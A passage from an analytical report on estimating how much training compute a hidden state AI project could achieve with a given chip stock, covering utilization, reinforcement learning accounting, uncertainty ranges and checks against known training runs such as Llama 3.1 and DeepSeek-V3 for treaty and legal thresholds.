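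At the other extreme, SemiAnalysis claimed, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That is the purchase price of a fleet, whereas the $5.6 million reported for the training run is two months' rent on a small part of it, so comparing chip time is fairer. SemiAnalysis listed 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s, which together are about 27,700 H100e. The reported run would have used a little over 1% of what such a fleet could do in a year. The true share could be several times higher and still be small, because some of the chips may have arrived after the run and others may have been serving users or working for the hedge fund.

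The 2.8 million hours are roughly what a competent team would need to repeat the run if it already had DeepSeek's recipe. The size of the fleet is a better guide to the compute needed to develop that recipe.

### Copying a recipe or working alone

A covert project could start from methods and models that others have already developed. DeepSeek has published nearly all of its methods in detail, and other developers have released whole models. A team can also use distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. CSIS compares this to the drug industry, where a generic copy costs very little to make even though finding a new medicine costs billions.

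If copying saves experiments, companies behind the leaders should put a larger share of their compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Even MiniMax spent more than three quarters of its R&D compute on things other than final runs. Companies do this because they develop several products at once and test ideas for the next model while the current one trains. A state may lack these reasons, since a project that wants only one model has less to explore.

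Working alone, however, can require more experiments, which leaves less compute for the final model. A published recipe covers what worked on its developer's chips and may need changes on others, as Reflection AI found when it moved to Blackwell. Some settings must also be found again for each model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes running multiple reinforcement learning experiments to find good settings for a given base model. For an earlier stage of fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters) at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 GPU-hours, four times as many as a single attempt.

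Trial runs also reduce the risk of wasting chip time on a failed main run. If a project that skips them has a one-in-four chance of having to start over halfway through its main run, it loses 12.5% of that run's chip time on average. Tests that took 10% and removed the risk would therefore save more chip time than they used.

A team that wants to improve on published methods needs many more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of progress in methods as proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. With the same staff and a tenth of the compute for experiments, progress would be 35% as fast. The exponents are one researcher's choice, but it is hard to dispute that less compute for experiments slows progress. A covert project that moves chips from experiments to its main run therefore makes that run larger but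 improves its methods less.

### Counting reinforcement learning

So far, "the run" has mostly meant pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate many attempts at each task before it can train on them. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. But the model generates each attempt one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token. One fetch can serve many attempts if the chips process them together, but the arithmetic units are still idle much of the time.

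Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. Measured rates are scarce. Suppose writing attempts runs at 5% utilization and training on them at 30%. For each parameter and token, writing takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of chip time and training takes 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20. Writing then takes two thirds of the time but performs a quarter of the operations, and utilization for the whole stage is about 13%.

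The share of compute that goes to post-training has changed quickly. Post-training took 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI allowed for post-training compute equal to anywhere from 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. Dean guessed that post-training would make up 40% of a leading company's training compute in 2024 and 60% in 2026.

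Reinforcement learning adds fewer operations to the total than the same time spent on pretraining. If the example stock ran pretraining for half the year at 35% utilization and reinforcement learning for the other half at 10%, average utilization would be 22.5%, and the total would be 6.3e25 FLOP instead of 9.8e25. The lower total wouldn't imply a weaker model, because the reinforcement learning might well make the model better.

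Rules can also be unclear about which of these operations count. California's SB 53 and MIRI's draft treaty both count reinforcement learning, but a developer could still claim that only the updates train the model and that writing attempts is just using it. That claim is harder to defend under the EU's AI Act, whose preamble includes generating synthetic data among the activities that count. Writing accounts for 25% of the operations if a team trains on every attempt, and 77% if the model writes ten attempts for each one the team keeps. An estimate that might fall near a threshold should give the total with and without the writing.

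### Shares to use

No published record shows how a state with one hidden stock and one goal would divide its chip time. The values below are judgments, and they assume that the year begins when the chips start working.

| Use of chip time | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments and tests | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Abandoned runs | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 10% | 2% |
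| Evaluating and using models | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| **Largest run** | **25%** | **60%** | **90%** |
| **FLOP in the largest run** | **2.5e25** | **5.9e25** | **8.8e25** |

The low share is slightly above MiniMax's and describes a project that behaves like a company, with 20% for data generation taken from Dean's guess. The high share describes a team that copies a known design on chips it understands and runs into few problems. It is the right share for an inspector who wants to estimate the most a state could do. In the central case, the time for experiments would be enough for about 25 trial runs at a hundredth of the main run's size. Using the finished model takes a small share in every column because a covert project has no customers and can use all its chips to run the model once training ends.

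The totals assume 35% utilization throughout, so they need the correction above if reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the run. "Abandoned runs" includes only work the team gives up on, because availability already accounts for work repeated after a failure. An analyst who counts run length from the first day of the main run should deduct only the chips diverted during that run and leave out earlier experiments.

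Better evidence could come from declared chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the chip-hours of every job, sort them into categories such as R&D, internal use and serving customers, and publish the totals. This would replace estimates from leaked accounts with measurements, but the measurements would cover companies rather than secret projects.

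For the example stock, the share determines whether the largest run comes close to California's threshold or reaches only a quarter of it. The run exceeds the treaty draft's limit of 1e24 FLOP in either case, since even the low case is 25 times that limit. A project of this size could exceed the treaty limit with just one of its larger experiments, before the main run began.

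## Complete estimates, and how to check them against known training runs

An analyst who has a value for every factor can convert a stock of chips into a FLOP total. The three cases below cover the 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, the 10,000 H100s in the running example, and the 500,000 H100e that the AI Futures Project assumes for its hidden project.

### Sixteen chips

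Scher and colleagues limit undeclared clusters to 16 H100s, partly because so few chips would take a long time to exceed the draft's training limits. They calculate that such a cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 1e22 FLOP, above which training needs approval, and two years to reach 1e24 FLOP, above which the draft prohibits training.

Both figures assume 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". The 16 chips have a combined 8-bit peak of 3.17e16 FLOP/s. At half that speed, 1.58e16 FLOP/s, 1e22 operations take 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. But half of the 8-bit peak equals the full 16-bit peak, and DeepSeek achieved only 35% of the 16-bit peak in its best-documented run. In the table, the assumptions change one at a time.

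| Assumptions | Useful FLOP/s | Time to 1e22 FLOP | Time to 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the 8-bit peak | 1.58e16 | 7.3 days | 2.0 years |
| 50% of the 16-bit peak | 7.9e15 | 15 days | 4.0 years |
| 35% of the 16-bit peak | 5.5e15 | 21 days | 5.7 years |
| The same, with 95% availability | 5.3e15 | 22 days | 6.0 years |
| The same, with 4% of chips failing each year | 5.3e15 at first | 22 days | 6.9 years |

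At the Llama 3 failure rate, a 16-chip cluster would stop unexpectedly about once every four months, and 95% availability allows the owner almost a week to fix each failure. A cluster this small also loses little time to slow networks, so 35% utilization may be too low an estimate for a skilled owner. Two years is still best treated as the shortest time in which 16 H100s could reach 1e24 FLOP, with four to seven years more likely.

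Newer chips would not shorten the training time, because the draft measures a cluster's capacity as speed multiplied by the number of bits. Whatever chips an owner chooses, their combined 8-bit speed can't exceed that of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues also mention lowering the limit to 8 H100s, which would roughly double the times in the table.

The draft's limit of 1e23 FLOP on further training of older models is easier to break. Sixteen H100s would reach it in 73 days under the draft's assumptions, and in 220 days at 35% utilization and 95% availability. An owner who starts from a downloaded model could therefore break the treaty within a year on unmonitored hardware.

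### Ten thousand chips, and half a million

The 10,000 H100s perform 9.8e25 FLOP in a year at 35% utilization and 90% availability. The full estimate also allows for wear, several sites, and work other than the largest run. Suppose the state has divided the chips among four large sites.

The third case comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, also known as Plan A. In the branch with a hidden project of 500,000 H100e, we assume the project has 20 sites of 25,000 H100e each, because a single site with all 500,000 would be hard to hide and would lose much more time to failures.

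| Step | Four sites, 10,000 H100s | FLOP so far | Twenty sites, 500,000 H100e | FLOP so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed for one year | 9.89e18 FLOP/s | 3.1e26 | 4.95e20 FLOP/s | 1.6e28 |
| Utilization | 35% | 1.1e26 | 35% | 5.5e27 |
| Availability | 90% | 9.8e25 | 90% | 4.9e27 |
| Chips still working, on average | 98% | 9.6e25 | 98% | 4.8e27 |
| Time not spent waiting for other sites | 95% | 9.1e25 | 95% | 4.6e27 |
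| Share of chip time in the largest run | 60% | **5.5e25** | 60% | **2.7e27** |
| Learning kept despite separate sites | 90% | **4.9e25** | 70% | **1.9e27** |

The second-to-last row is the one to compare with legal thresholds, and the bottom row, the single-site equivalent, is the one to compare with known models.

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, one of the largest known training runs, at about 5e26 FLOP. A newer figure comes from *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026), which cites *The New York Times* for the claim that OpenAI's training runs grew from 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 to about fifty million times as many for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 9e26, almost twice the Grok 4 figure.

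| Compared with | FLOP | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft's limit | 1e24 | 1/6 | 55 times | 2,700 times |
| EU threshold | 1e25 | 1/60 | 5.5 times | 270 times |
| California's threshold | 1e26 | 1/600 | about half | 27 times |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 1/3,000 | 1/10 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 9e26 | 1/5,400 | 1/18 | 2.1 times |

The column for 16 H100s assumes that they work on one model all year, at 35% utilization and 95% availability.

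In a year, the 10,000 chips could train a model with about as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of December 2023. Better algorithms would make the new model more capable, but it would be far from the largest of its time. Epoch AI estimated that the first model above 1e26 FLOP, Grok 3, appeared in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. That count includes only notable, publicly announced models.

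A training run on the 500,000 H100e could be larger than every known run of 2026. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's view that a hidden project would progress slowly. The AI Futures Project compares the hidden project with open projects that have hundreds of times as much compute for research, whereas the table compares individual training runs. Its scenario also starts in 2029, when the largest open runs might be much larger than today's.

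The total also depends on which chips make up the 500,000 H100e. If they are all Rubins counted by 8-bit speed, the largest run would shrink from 2.7e27 to about 1.3e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, though training in 8-bit arithmetic would recover some of the difference.

### Giving each factor a range

A single number such as 5.5e25 FLOP doesn't show how uncertain an outsider's estimate is, so the next table gives a range for each factor in the 10,000-chip case. The analyst is 90% sure that each factor's true value lies within its range. The ranges for the number of chips and their average speed are illustrative, and the others follow from the evidence on each factor. The last column shows each factor's share of the total uncertainty.

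| Factor | Low | Central | High | Share of uncertainty (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 6,700 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 19% |
| Average speed per chip, in H100e | 0.77 | 1 | 1.3 | 8% |
| Utilization | 25% | 35% | 50% | 14% |
| Availability | 70% | 90% | 97% | 4% |
| Chips still working, on average | 96% | 98% | 99% | under 0.1% |
| Time not spent waiting for other sites | 80% | 95% | 100% | 2% |
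| Share of chip time in the largest run | 25% | 60% | 90% | 54% |

Combining these ranges by multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones gives 5.4e24 to 2.6e26 FLOP. The top is 49 times the bottom, and an analyst could not tell from this range whether the run would pass the EU's threshold.

That range is far too wide, because it assumes every factor is extreme in the same direction at once. If the seven factors are independent and each has a 5% chance of exceeding its high value, the chance that all seven do is 0.05^7, or less than one in a billion. In practice, some factors turn out higher than expected and others lower, so the errors partly cancel.

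An analyst can allow for this with a pocket calculator. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the spread of a sum of independent quantities follows from adding squares:

**upward error = e^√(sum of [ln(high ÷ central)]²)**

**downward error = e^√(sum of [ln(central ÷ low)]²)**

For utilization, the upward term is ln(50 ÷ 35) = 0.36, and its square is 0.13. The seven upward squares add up to 0.53. The square root of that sum is 0.73, which gives an upward factor of e^0.73 = 2.1. The downward squares add up to 1.21, which gives a downward factor of 3.0. The estimate of 5.5e25 FLOP therefore has a 90% range of about 1.8e25 (5.5e25 ÷ 3.0) to 1.1e26 (5.5e25 × 2.1). The top is now only six times the bottom. The whole range lies above the EU's threshold, and the chance of passing California's is less than one in ten.

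The other method is simulation, which Epoch AI used in its study of smuggled chips. A program draws a random value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The analyst then sorts the results and takes the 500th and the 9,500th as the ends of the 90% range. Simulation takes more work but better handles lopsided ranges and limits, such as a share that cannot exceed 100%. Here the median would be a little under 5e25 FLOP, below the product of the central values, because several ranges extend further down than up.

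### Which factor matters most

More than half of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the share of chip time that goes to the largest training run, and almost none comes from wear. Evidence about what the state wants the chips for, such as training one large model or running a research program, would therefore narrow the estimate more than anything an inspector could learn about the machines.

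The ranking of the sources of uncertainty depends on the question, however. An inspector who wants to know the most training a state could do should fix the share at 90%. The estimate then rises to 8.2e25 FLOP, with a range of 4.2e25 to 1.5e26, and the chance of passing California's threshold rises to about 30%. The number of chips now contributes the most uncertainty, about 40% of the total, followed by utilization at 30%.

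Run length has no range here because the question fixes it at one year. An analyst who does not know when a run began should add a row for it. For a recent discovery, that row could easily add more uncertainty than the others, because twelve months on the same chips gives four times the compute of three.

### Factors that move together

Adding squares works only if the factors are independent, and some of them are not. An inexperienced team is likely to have low utilization, slow restarts and several abandoned runs. These errors push the total in the same direction, so they cancel less than the calculation assumes. For two factors with logarithmic errors *a* and *b*, the combined error is

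**√(*a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*)**

where *r* is their correlation, from −1 to 1. With *r* = 0 this is the earlier rule. With *r* = 1 the errors add in full, as they do when an analyst multiplies worst cases. If utilization, availability and the largest run's share all depended entirely on the team's skill, the range for the 10,000 chips would widen from 1.8e25–1.1e26 to 1.2e25–1.4e26 FLOP. The truth probably lies between these two ranges.

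Uncertainty about the number of sites creates a similar problem. With more sites, the chips may spend more time waiting and the model learns less per operation, but each site loses less time to failures. Suppose an analyst cannot tell whether the 10,000 chips are at four sites or 300. Drawing each factor separately could pair the short waits of four sites with the learning loss of 300. It is better to draw the number of sites first and then choose values that fit it. Four sites give a single-site equivalent of 4.9e25 FLOP. For 300 sites, with 20% of the time lost to waiting, 98% availability and a learning loss of 65%, the equivalent is 1.8e25 FLOP. The analyst should report both estimates, because their average would describe neither case.

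Epoch AI faced the same problem when it estimated how many chips sellers in China handled in 2025. It divided the year into the months before, during and after the US government's block on H20 sales, and multiplied its estimates for all three periods by one shared random factor, so that if smuggling was higher than expected in one period, it tended to be higher in the others too. Three independent draws would have partly canceled out, making the 2025 estimate look more certain than the one for 2024, for which the model made only one draw.

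Other errors offset each other. When an analyst derives a chip count from a site's electricity supply or from a sum of money, assuming newer chips lowers the count but raises the speed per chip. Treating the ranges for count and speed as independent would then overstate the uncertainty. Estimating the total in H100e directly avoids this problem.

### Checking the method on known runs

Agreement between two calculations proves little if both rest on the same assumption. A proper check needs a training run with separate records of the chip time and of the model's size and amount of training text. The 6-FLOP rule then gives the number of operations from the size and amount of text, without a guess about utilization.

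Many published FLOP figures can't be used to test the chip equation. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives a confidence level for each estimate and explains where it came from. The figure for Aramco's Metabrain comes from parameters and training text, so it could be compared with a separate estimate based on chips. The figure of 1.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus comes from the model's benchmark scores, so it can't show whether the equation works. Neither can a total that someone calculated from a chip count and an assumed utilization.

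Llama 3.1 405B passes the check. Meta reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, for which the rule gives 3.8e25 FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure. Meta also reports 30.84 million H100-hours, which is an average of about 14,400 chips over the 89 days that Epoch AI lists for the run. That is plausible for a cluster of up to 16,384 chips. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 1.1e26 FLOP in those hours, so overall utilization was 35%.

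That is lower than the 38% to 43% that Meta reports for the time when training was running. Dividing it by Meta's figures implies that the run made progress for 80% to 91% of the chip-hours. Meta's stated availability of more than 90% fits only the top of that range. The rest of the gap could come from chip-hours spent on other parts of the project, or from comparing tokens, which the 6-FLOP rule leaves out.

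The table shows the same check for four other runs. Its last two columns give the equation's prediction from chip time alone, assuming 35% utilization and 90% availability, and how that prediction compares with the actual figure.

| Run | Chip-hours | FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule | Overall utilization | Predicted FLOP | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 30.84 million, H100 | 3.8e25 | 35% | 3.5e25 | 0.9 |
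| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.66 million, H800 | 3.3e24 | 35% | 3.0e24 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 2.38 million, H100 | 2.2e24 | 26% | 2.7e24 | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 5.0 million, H100 | 4.1e24 | 23% | 5.6e24 | 1.4 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 1.62 million, B300 | 1.3e24 | 10% | 4.1e24 | 3.1 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout each have 17 billion active parameters. Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, using 2,048 B300s for 33 days.

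The prediction is within 40% for four of the five runs. The central value for utilization came from the DeepSeek-V3 run, so that run is not an independent test. The other three are one dense model and two mixtures of experts. Meta is a skilled team using chips it knows, so the central value should work best here.

Trinity Large falls clearly below the recommended range for a skilled team on unfamiliar chips. That range starts at 15%, or 13.5% after downtime, and the run reached 10%. The model is unusually sparse, with only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters active for each token, so the chips do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. The B300 was also new when the run took place. An analyst who expects a very sparse model on recent chips should lower the bottom of the range to about 10%.

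### What the size of a discrepancy suggests

When two estimates of the same run disagree, the ratio between them often points to the mistake. Several errors can occur together, so a ratio of six may come from one error of a factor of two and another of a factor of three.

- **1.1 to 1.4 times:** one estimate leaves out downtime or subtracts it twice, or counts recalculated work.
- **2 times:** 8-bit speed with 16-bit utilization, peak speed with sparsity, or dies counted as chips.
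- **3 times:** A100s counted as H100s, or a utilization that is too high for a sparse model or a weak team.
- **4 times:** the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity, applied to 16-bit training.
- **7 times:** H20s counted as H100s.
- **10 to 20 times:** a company's whole yearly compute taken for one run, or all parameters counted instead of the active ones.
- **1,000 times:** a slip between prefixes, such as peta and exa.
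- **3,600 times:** hours entered as seconds.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) provides an example of how to use the list. It estimates that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, based on two calculations. In the first, spending $244 billion a year for three years buys enough chips to perform 1.2e29 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit throughput. The second extrapolates Nvidia's sales to get 27 million H100e, which the paper says would perform around 3e29 FLOP.

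At the same 40% utilization, 27 million H100e perform 1.8e29 FLOP in 100 days, so the headline figure is about right. The second figure, 3e29, is 1.6 times too high on that assumption, because reaching it would take 65% of the 8-bit peak. The larger issue is that 40% is a normal utilization for 16-bit arithmetic, but Berg and Ho apply it to the 8-bit peak. At 35% of the 16-bit peak, the same chips perform 8e28 FLOP. The headline figure is 2.5 times that, mostly because the 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak.

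The forecast's power figure has a related weakness. Berg and Ho multiply the chips' power requirement by the same utilization of 0.4 to get 7.4 gigawatts. But a chip running at 40% of its peak computing speed draws far more than 40% of its peak power, because moving data and keeping the circuits ready also take electricity. Without that multiplication, the requirement would be 18.5 gigawatts. An inspector who used this method to estimate a site's chip count from its power supply would get a number up to 2.5 times too high.

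A second example is gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Scher and colleagues cite about 5e24 FLOP for its training to show that recent models exceed their limit of 1e24. OpenAI reports that the run took 2.1 million H100-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed 7.5e24 FLOP in that time, so 5e24 would mean a utilization of 67%, about twice that of Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek-V3. At full 8-bit speed, 5e24 would mean a utilization of 33%, which suggests that the estimate combined an ordinary 16-bit utilization with the 8-bit speed.

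Correcting for this leaves 2.5e24 FLOP, which is probably still too high. gpt-oss-120B has 5.1 billion active parameters, so by the 6-FLOP rule, that total would correspond to 82 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. A further overestimate of about three times would be consistent with a very sparse model or a run that spent many of its hours on reinforcement learning. At the 10% utilization that Trinity Large achieved, the total would be 7.5e23 FLOP, or a more ordinary 24 trillion tokens. gpt-oss-120B would then fall below the limit that it supposedly exceeds by a factor of five.

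In the European Commission's example of a billion-parameter model, 50% utilization also implies an implausible 108 trillion training tokens, while 10% implies 22 trillion. The developer knows how many tokens it used, so the Commission could settle the matter by asking for that number.
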